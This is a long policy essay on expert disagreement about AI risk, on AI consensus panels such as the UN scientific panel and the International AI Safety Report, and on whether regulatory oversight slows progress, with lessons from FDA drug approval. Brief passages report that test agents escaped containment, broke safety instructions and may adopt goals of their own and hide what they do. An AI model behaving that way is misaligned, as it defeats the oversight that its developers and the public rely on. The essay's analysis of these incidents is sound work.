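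Other disagreements come from differing definitions, and some of these are only apparent. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a poll by the publication Cybernews in which 22% of 103 researchers said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it in 2050, if it comes this century. But Cybernews defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while the institute defined it as one that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker.

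The institute also asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, which is a prediction about opinion as well as technology. Critics of *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, pointed out that the institute had reported a similar forecast as the probability of the rapid scenario. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. The institute has since corrected the wording.

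Small changes in wording can change the answers even of the same group of people. When AI Impacts asked when there would be an even chance of automating every occupation, instead of every task, the forecast moved from 2042 to 2098. It is hard to see why employers would wait 56 years to use machines that do everything better and more cheaply, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap.

Journalists add to the confusion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that headlines about the 2023 survey announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the survey question had also covered humanity permanently losing power. A summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade."

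Other researchers' numbers are no easier to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who gives no number but speaks of a "meaningful risk" of losing control "in the very near term".

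Experts' values matter when they move from estimating a risk to recommending what to do about it. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Among respondents, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, although 51% had given the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% of all respondents saw a risk that large but did not choose a slower pace. They may care more about the benefits that a delay would postpone, or doubt that slower development would be safer. Saeri and colleagues judged that the Delphi experts' disputes about who is responsible for a risk were also largely about values, so more data would not settle them.

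### Can officials use a probability of extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They reasoned that such an estimate could be justified by how often similar events have happened, as an insurer's is, by a tested theory, as an astronomer's estimate of an asteroid strike is, or by the forecaster's record. AI extinction has no earlier cases and no tested theory, so only the forecaster's record remains, and a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence of skill at predicting very rare events.

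The usual way of scoring forecasts shows why. On a yes-or-no question, a common penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 0.01% gets an average penalty about 0.0001 higher than someone who gives the true chance. Saying 40% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every danger this rare a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

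Others object to the numbers on similar grounds. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, worries about how people use such figures and complains that Hubinger's 10% lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. She also misstates his ten-year estimate as one for 2030.

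Hinton told the BBC in September that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, but he thought 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable figure and that people should obviously be cautious. A related argument is that a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

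Experts who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still agree on a policy, depending on what it costs. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and a precaution would cut its probability by a tenth, the precaution is worth $10 billion at a probability of 1%, $100 billion at 10% and $250 billion at 25%. Those probabilities are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the AI Impacts survey. If the precaution costs $5 billion, the middle half of respondents should all support it despite their disagreement. If it costs $150 billion, a person at the median should reject it and one at the upper quartile should accept it. Even $5 billion is too much at the 0.08% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for 2030 under slow progress, because the precaution would then be worth only $0.8 billion.

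Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to object to measures with large downsides, such as a long halt to development, if the case for them rests mainly on a survey average. Their argument is much weaker against measures with small downsides. It applies equally to anyone who gives a confident estimate close to zero, because no earlier cases or tested theory support that estimate either.

### Agreement on smaller questions

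Experts agree more when the question is narrower. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about AI making false information easier to spread, 77% about the manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

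Saeri and colleagues set a strict test for consensus about who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. At least 90% of answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to match it exactly. Ratings of how vulnerable groups such as users and developers are met this test 81% of the time when the median was "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of the time when it was "moderately vulnerable". The experts mostly agreed that users and the public are highly exposed, and that developers of general-purpose models bear the most responsibility. They assigned similar responsibility to governments, regulators and standards bodies, so they did not want to leave safety to the companies. Only nine panel members came from frontier companies, and a panel with more of them might have answered differently.

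The experts agreed much less about priorities. Each chose three of the 24 risks as their main concerns, and 27% of them chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5% of them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates of the chance that AI would cause a major harmful event by 2050, at 62% and 70% respectively. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Optimists and pessimists on the panel also agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt.

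*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, by Rishi Bommasani, proposes seeking consensus on specific topics where policymakers need to know which measures are technically feasible. Cyberattacks look like a good first topic because they rank near the top in both the Delphi study and the institute's forecasts, and evaluators can test much of the relevant ability directly.

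## Can a consensus panel keep up with AI?

Expert agreement, even on a narrow topic such as cyberattacks, helps officials only while it applies to the AI models people are using. The case against consensus panels is that their evidence goes out of date while the members work towards agreement. Pressure to agree also makes them drop their disagreements, and whoever appoints them largely chooses their conclusions in advance. On this argument, a panel cannot settle disputes about AI.

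A panel often can't fix one of these faults without making another worse. If it consults fewer people, it finishes sooner, but the choice of those people matters more.

### How the climate panel reaches agreement

People who defend consensus panels usually point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Bommasani describes its procedure in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. Governments and organisations nominate experts and submit their CVs and publication lists. A bureau of experts chooses the authors for their expertise, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors divide into three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it.

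Each group reaches its conclusions by discussion, without voting. Outside experts review the drafts in several rounds. If the authors remain uncertain, they use calibrated language, in which each fixed term stands for a range of probabilities. "Very likely", for example, means a chance of at least 90%. They can also describe competing interpretations, and the panel attaches comments from dissenting authors and reviewers.

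Government representatives then go through a short summary for policymakers line by line. There are 195 member states, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). The governments can change the wording, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, according to *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025). More than 700 selected authors and thousands of reviewers worked through tens of thousands of articles and produced about 8,000 pages. The next cycle will end in 2029 or 2030.

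In return, the summary has unusual authority. Governments have agreed to every line, so they seldom question it in climate treaty negotiations. A panel can therefore settle a scientific dispute, at least among governments, if it has enough time and evidence.

The panel could save time by having AI systems read and summarise the research. Buck and colleagues warn that this could undermine its authority, because much of the panel's value lies in the discussions through which hundreds of scientists, and then governments, reach a shared view. An AI system could produce the text without anyone having been persuaded of its conclusions.

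Government approval takes time and can also make a panel's findings less accurate. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

### Three bodies for AI

The International AI Safety Report was much quicker. Britain commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio led the writers, who had an interim edition ready by May 2024. They saved time by using some research that had not been peer reviewed. Britain also gave Bengio full editorial control, so nobody could hold up the text. Advisers from 30 countries could still object, and Ireland's representative published a dissent complaining that the tone was "excessively negative". Pouget and colleagues point out that the writers could not use companies' confidential data,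 which limited what they could report about the newest models.

The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in early 2025. Bengio's team published two short updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms the following February. The United States requested a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and this objection is part of a broader US case against global governance of AI. The members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online,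 and published their preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

The European Commission appointed the EU's Scientific Panel in June 2026 to help enforce the AI Act. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission can then demand information or evaluate the model. The panel has also helped less formally. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026), after a special meeting on 9 October the members supplied questions for the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent cases of lost control. The Commission asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment and to explain what they had changed as a result.

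| Body | Task | Who chooses | Speed | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise research on the risks of general-purpose AI | Britain chose the chair; governments nominated advisers | Interim edition in six months, later full editions and short updates | Advisers can dissent; the chair controls the text |
| UN panel | Summarise research on AI's benefits and risks, except military uses | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them | First report in four months, then annual reports and briefs | Members agree broadly, but need not endorse every point |
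| EU Scientific Panel | Advise the regulator and alert it to risks | The European Commission | Questions to companies within seven weeks of a special meeting | An alert requires reason to suspect a risk, not proof |

Setting these bodies up was the slowest part. Governments agreed in September 2024 that the UN should have a scientific panel, and its first report came out 21 months later, but the experts needed only about four of those months. The EU got its panel almost two years after the AI Act came into force in August 2024. This weakens the complaint that experts cannot agree in time, because most of the delay came from governments creating the panels, which they only have to do once.

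Pouget and colleagues had recommended that the UN run a slow process in which governments helped write the report, while a separate body of scientists assessed advanced AI every year. The UN chose speed and independence from governments instead. That made a report in four months possible, but it also means that no government has committed itself to the text in the way that governments do with the climate summaries.

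### How quickly does the evidence age?

The United Nations panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If it doubles every four months, the change over any period is

change = 2^(months ÷ 4)

With a doubling time of four months, six-month-old evidence predates a 2.8-fold change (2^1.5), and year-old evidence predates an eightfold one (2^3). With a doubling time of seven months, the figures are 1.8 and 3.3. A cycle as long as the climate panel's last one would span 24 doublings at the faster rate, so its timetable would be too slow for AI.

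The latest test results in the UN panel's report were from the spring of 2026, about two months before it came out. At the faster rate, that gap amounts to a 1.4-fold change that the report didn't cover. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, a second annual report is due in time for a meeting of governments in May 2027. Just before then, the latest results in the first report will be about a year old.

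Short reports can fill the gap. In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed that the panel's working groups publish regular reports with updates six months later, as well as special reports when something important happens. The UN panel did something similar on 21 September 2026, when it published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's test agents about ten weeks after the incident. At the faster rate, that delay corresponds to a 1.5-fold change.

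The brief was quick partly because it skipped some checks. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version", and in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The UN's announcement, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two readings of the incident. One is that OpenAI overlooked basic security, and the other, more worrying, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. Yet the announcement also says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", which is a lot to conclude about a whole field ten weeks after one incident, even with earlier research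 suggesting the same thing.

A test score may be out of date within weeks, but some findings last much longer. On 1 July the panel also reported that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions, and that agents had broken safety instructions in laboratories. OpenAI's test agents escaped later that month. The panel's evidence was then out of date, but its conclusion had more support than before. A panel can help its readers by dating its measurements and separating them from conclusions that would still hold after a better model is released.

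The eightfold figure is also a poor measure of how much danger a panel would miss. Suppose breaking into a hospital's network takes a skilled person 20 hours. A model whose time horizon grows eightfold from 15 minutes to 2 hours is still far from being able to do it, whereas one that goes from 5 hours to 40 has passed the 20-hour threshold. Even then, the risk depends on the safeguards, how many people want to attack hospitals and whether the defenders have the same model. Horizons at a 50% success rate are especially hard to interpret, because an attacker can try again after a failure, while the hospital could not use a tool that fails half the time.

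METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. The preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of about three hours at an 80% success rate, but it had already reached the 16-hour limit at a 50% success rate, so a four-month doubling time is an extrapolation for the strongest models.

### Does agreement hide dissent?

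Maria Ressa, who chairs the UN panel with Bengio, told reporters that its members included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This standard makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it can also exclude information that officials need.

Suppose that 30 members of a 40-person panel put the chance of some disaster at 1%, and the other 10 put it at 30%. All 40 could sign a statement that the chance is at least 1%. A government considering a precaution that is worth its cost only if the chance is above 5% would read this and probably do nothing. If the panel had published the split, the government would have seen that a quarter of the experts put the chance far above 5%, and that the average estimate was about 8%.

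Bommasani acknowledges that critics make a similar complaint about the IPCC. They say its contributors find it easiest to agree on expected outcomes they can quantify, so they may leave out or play down extreme ones. This would be a more serious fault in a panel on AI, because experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accuse the UN panel of this. Its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but they find a "smoothed broad consensus" and no account of how members decided when they disagreed.

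The accusation is only partly fair, because the panel does describe conflicting evidence. It reports that employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. It notes that experts dispute whether AI interfered in particular elections. It also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, such as how much AI would help someone start a pandemic. But a reader can't tell whether one member or fifteen doubted a particular finding, or why. In February, Britain's delegate had already urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

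Tucker and colleagues want the panel to state how much agreement counts as consensus, present the competing views where there is none, and use calibrated language as the IPCC does. This remedy would not take long, because recording a disagreement can be quicker than resolving it. The advisers on the hydrogen bomb, for example, all opposed an all-out effort to build it but differed on how firmly to renounce it, and they set out both positions in signed statements within a two-day meeting.

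Chatham House, a think tank in London, warns that the UN's consensus process may reduce agreements on AI to the lowest common denominator. That warning applies to governments negotiating with one another, whereas the panel's members serve in their personal capacity. Their caution did not make all their findings bland. Ressa told reporters that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow people's instructions.

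### Do the people who choose the members choose the result?

The choice of members matters most when a panel has to pick a side. If a field is evenly split, replacing a few members can reverse the majority. Replacing them would matter less if the panel instead listed the field's views and the reasons for them, because a view needs only one competent advocate to be listed. A panel of 40 members drawn at random would have a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of missing a view held by a tenth of the field, compared with 43% for a panel of eight.

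But nobody draws panels at random. The UN Secretary-General recommended the 40 members, and governments voted on them as a single list. Ukraine abstained over the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Under a rule of broad consensus, those four might be able to block a conclusion, though they could not impose one.

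A panel's members also influence which subjects it covers. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN report gives most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which some of the panel's best-known members study, and much less to the everyday harms of existing systems. They don't doubt these members' integrity, but they complain that without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, nobody can tell whether the emphasis comes from the evidence or from the membership.

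Bengio led the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose report cites his earlier one on several central points. If the two reports reach the same conclusion, officials should not count this as two independent confirmations.

Tucker and colleagues also question the panel's independence from its funders and from the companies it assesses. The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the work or supported it in kind, but the panel did not publish the amounts or any conditions. The panel warns that developers test their own systems, yet it relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Its secretariat sits in a UN office that has its own policies on AI. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give that office the job and wanted to draw on several UN bodies.

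The panel has some protection, because its members promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence of capture. The panel's reliance on developers' results is hard to avoid, since the companies control access to their newest models. Still, a promise of independence is less convincing than a record that outsiders can check. The European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes its experts' declarations of interest in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' interests too, and to have a committee that can exclude someone from a topic. Dignum, one of the five critics, wanted the panel to exist and sat on the UN body that recommended creating it.

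Even the definition of AI can be controversial. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The UN panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and does not mention their designers. Salvaggio fears that policies built on this definition will overlook the developers' responsibility. The definition alone seems unlikely to have that effect, because elsewhere in its report the panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, and notes that private companies make many of them.

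The panel claims a strictly scientific mandate, but in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that questions such as how countries should attract private investment in AI are political. He is right that choosing the questions is political, as Jasanoff was about framing in general. Better disclosure cannot make that choice neutral, but it would let people see who made it and object.

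Disclosure can help a panel earn the trust of people who doubt its methods, but it would not satisfy the United States, which objects to the UN having this role at all.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Even a well-run panel cannot settle most disputes about the future of AI within a few months. The IPCC has had more than 35 years to work on a subject whose physics stays the same. The critics are therefore right that a panel on AI should not be expected to rule on forecasts the way the planned science court would have ruled on facts. It can still rule on some questions of measurement, such as whether a test is sound, and report the rest of the dispute.

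Officials who have to decide in the meantime face the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may make needless or wrong rules, but if they wait, they may act too late. Abolishing every panel would not remove the dilemma, because a company's engineers also have to make decisions about models before anyone knows how people will use them.

The United Nations panel gives several reasons why the evidence lags. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. A model may do well on a public test because its training data contained the answers. Many tests have also become so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one, and researchers need more time and money to build harder tests.

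How long a government should wait for a panel's findings depends on how likely the harm is to come first. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger will cause $10 billion of damage unless a rule costing $2 billion prevents it. Acting now costs $2 billion either way. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, the government pays for the rule later, and also suffers the damage if that comes before the findings. If a real danger has a 20% chance of doing its damage first, waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × ($2 billion + 0.2 × $10 billion), or $1.2 billion, so the government should wait. If the chance is 70%, the expected cost is $2.7 billion, so it should act now. The two options cost the same at about 47%.

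The calculation assumes that the panel gets the answer right and that the rule works. It shows that speed matters in itself, because a panel that reports in ten weeks instead of a year leaves less time for damage to occur before it reports. It also shows that "wait for the science" and "act before it is too late" can each be good advice, depending on the danger.

Governments can also take measures short of a full rule. The UN panel, which calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", recommends tracking how systems behave after release and collecting reports of incidents. These measures are less burdensome than a ban and produce the evidence that officials lack. The EU's alerts also let experts prompt an investigation on suspicion while the scientific argument continues. It is still unknown whether the Commission will act on an alert, and in November 2026 the UN panel was still deciding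 the scope of its first work.

### A conference in place of a panel

Bommasani wrote his proposal before the UN panel existed. He argues that researchers have ways to produce and summarise evidence on AI policy, but no established way to form a consensus about it. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best summary available, but thinks producing it is already too much work for the same group to take on consensus-building as well. He considers the summits where governments discuss AI too political for the task. At the 2023 summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke about threats to humanity as a whole. In 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said at another summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

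He would give the task to the NeurIPS conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and he suggests three cheap trials. A working group could meet throughout the year and present its conclusions there. The organisers could invite papers that survey researchers' views or explain why studies conflict. They could also hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference to see how much they agree.

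Two of his examples are technical questions that laws already depend on. The AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with "state of the art" methods, but researchers have not agreed which methods those are. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers think computing power is a reasonable way to decide which models need scrutiny, but others consider it a poor guide to risk.

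Bommasani expects many researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He replies that the conference already influences what the field believes through the papers it chooses, that it accepts work on policy, and that its scope has grown throughout its history. He would also limit the conference to questions that need scientific expertise, such as which tests to trust, and would not have it address whether governments should regulate AI.

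He answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided by noting that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC brought them closer. People who disagree about the main question can often agree on how to measure something, or on what evidence would reduce their uncertainty. In his example from the first International AI Safety Report, experts disagree about how dangerous it is to let anyone download a model, but broadly accept that the right measure is how much risk this adds beyond what people could do anyway.

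This answer is convincing for measurement. It also helps a panel keep up with AI, because agreement on how to run a test lasts longer than any score. It is less convincing for forecasts, because climate scientists had decades of observations to help them agree, whereas AI researchers may be arguing about systems that don't exist yet.

NeurIPS depends on AI companies for money and attendance, which is a bigger problem than Bommasani allows. He thinks the conference could manage it much as it handles conflicts of interest in paper reviews. But an editor can replace one conflicted reviewer with any of thousands of others, while a rule about which models need scrutiny would affect all the large sponsors at once. NeurIPS also has far more people who build models than people who know how laboratories or hospitals fail. It would therefore be better suited to agreeing on how to test a model's ability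 to attack software than to estimating how much harm the attacks would do.

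## Does oversight by agencies and committees slow progress?

An agency that has to approve a model can delay its release, unlike researchers who agree on how to test it. Critics of oversight believe these delays do more harm than they prevent.

### The case against slowing down

Kratsios gave the fullest official version of this case in his New Delhi speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He compares AI with nuclear power, which he describes as a foundation for abundance that the world left unused for decades. He says that obsessions with risk "become excuses for bureaucratic management and centralization", and that measures taken in the name of safety make it more likely that someone will use AI for tyrannical control. He wants each country to make its own rules, sector by sector, by updating its existing laws.

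He also thinks Americans are slow to adopt AI partly because they don't trust it, and he accepts that policies protecting the public interest are necessary to earn that trust, a concession his critics could use. He objects to global bodies and to rules about speculative risks, but not to all rules.

The United States took this position into its year as host of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). Canada wanted to balance innovation with public trust and safety. On 2 September all the members endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), a non-binding text. Under this text, governments should first apply their existing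 rules for each sector, and write new rules only for problems that the existing ones can't handle. Kratsios's example of such a problem was commercial drone delivery, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Under the principles, governments should also weigh "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they evaluate a rule.

The text is milder than some press reports suggested. Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* says the text calls on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, but the text has no such clause. The European Union could support it while keeping the AI Act. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke in favour of innovation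 at the meeting but warned that AI was creating new threats.

As of early December 2026, national leaders were due to consider the principles at a summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. The United States did not invite the heads of the UN, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026). On 19 November, President Trump told a meeting of Pacific countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (ABP Live, *APEC Summit*).

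Washington is more willing to cooperate when no new authority is involved. It endorsed the non-binding declaration from the New Delhi summit, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes. In November American officials also planned to discuss with China how the two countries could warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

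Much of the argument that oversight slows progress rests on a theory older than the present AI boom. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer, then a policy analyst at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argues that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". Anyone who wants to stop a product would have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and society would deal with lesser problems as they arise. Thierer opposes the precautionary principle, under which the innovator would first have to show that the product is safe. His main argument is that people learn what a technology is good for, and how it goes wrong, by trying it, so a rule that prevents every mistake also prevents this learning.

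Thierer makes an exception for harms that are very likely, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. The dispute over frontier AI is largely about whether it falls under that exception. Trial and error is a poor way to find out, because an error might be catastrophic.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and likened failing to build AI that could prevent deaths to murder. In an essay earlier that year, *Why AI Will Save the World*, he divided supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely fear AI, and "bootleggers", who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. The names come from Prohibition, when preachers and illegal liquor sellers both benefited from the ban on alcohol. Andreessen is right that delay can kill, as it would if AI found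 a cure a year late, but releasing a dangerous system can also kill, so his argument needs an estimate of the deaths from each.

### Five ways to lose time or competition

Critics of oversight describe at least five different costs, and a government can avoid some of them while incurring others.

The most obvious delay comes from waiting for approval. If every model has to wait three months, the public always uses models that are three months old. At the UN panel's faster rate, with time horizons doubling every four months, a newly released model's horizon would be about 60% as long as the newest unreleased model's (2^(−3/4)). This ratio would stay the same from year to year. Progress itself would slow only if companies needed the income or feedback from one model to build the next, or if applications arrived faster than reviewers could handle them.

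Companies also have to pay for lawyers, tests and records, even when a rule causes no delay. These compliance costs make some products not worth developing, and nobody notices that they are missing.

Rules can favour incumbents because the same costs are a heavier burden for a small company. If paperwork cost $1 million, for example, it would take 0.1% of a $1 billion budget but half of a $2 million one. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small developers. The largest AI companies also don't act as though every rule helps them. They want less regulation or a role in writing it, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*.

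Officials have reason to delay, because they can expect headlines and hearings if they approve a product that hurts people, but they seldom hear from the people whom a delayed product would have helped. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in 1974 that he knew of no case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated it for failing to approve a drug. AIDS activists later showed that patients can make delay politically damaging for officials, but those activists knew which drugs they were waiting for.

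The last objection is that oversight centralises power. Matthew Petti argued in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026 that a ban on uncontrolled AI research would leave the technology to an unaccountable monopoly. He argued that the public would then lose both its understanding of AI and the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. This objection is only partly about delay, since a regulator that decided quickly could still abuse its power. It supports giving companies a right of appeal and making officials publish their reasons.

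### What happened to new drugs

Drug companies have long had to wait for an agency before selling a new medicine. A 1938 law required American companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it if the agency didn't object within a fixed period. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress required companies to also prove that a new drug worked, and to wait for the FDA's approval however long it took.

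In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the effect of the 1962 US law that required companies to prove a new drug worked before selling it. He built a statistical model from data before the law and used it to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced each year without it. The model predicted little change, but the actual number fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman also checked whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. If it had, fewer of the drugs introduced after it should have lost sales as doctors gave up on them. He found little sign of this, and concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

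The law may not have caused the whole fall, because companies were introducing fewer drugs in other countries too, and researchers may already have made the easier discoveries. To separate these causes, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain in 1978. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen threefold without the law, as Britain's did, then the law roughly halved it. Britain also tightened its controls after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

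Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker, and Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins challenged it in a 1975 comment. The estimate relies on doctors noticing when a drug doesn't work, which is hard if most of their patients would have recovered without it. A review of drugs marketed before 1962 suggests that doctors often failed to notice. By 1984 the FDA had found 1,051 of the 3,443 products, about 30%, ineffective. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter also questions the use of 1962 as a dividing line. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he describes how FDA officials had begun to ask for evidence of effectiveness before the law required it.

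Much of the FDA's delay in approving drugs clearly came from a shortage of staff, which left applications waiting in a queue. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money. In return, the agency had to meet deadlines, and it aimed to decide most ordinary applications within 12 months and urgent ones within six. By the end of the decade the typical approval took about one year instead of two, even though companies still had to prove that their drugs were safe and effective. The AIDS campaign had also pushed the agency to move faster, so the fees don't explain all of the change.

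Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. Even the lowest estimate of years saved is 2.5 times the highest estimate of years lost. But the deadlines may have done some harm. Carpenter and two colleagues, also in 2008, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to develop serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter's team was right, hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time than setting deadlines for the existing ones.

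That lesson should apply to AI, because any agency can have a queue. Peltzman's numbers apply much less well. Drug trials can take years because diseases can take years to develop, while evaluators can run many tests of an AI model in days or weeks. A patient who needs a new drug may have no other treatment, but a company waiting for a new model can usually keep using the old one. These differences suggest that delay would do less harm in AI. On the other hand, an AI model can harm people who never used it, while drugs mainly harm the people who take them. An agency can also order a drug off the shelves, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

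### What happened to apps

Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets researchers study compliance costs separately from approval delays, because app developers had to follow its rules but didn't need anyone's approval to launch a product. The law took effect in May 2018. It gives people in the European Union rights over their personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for serious violations.

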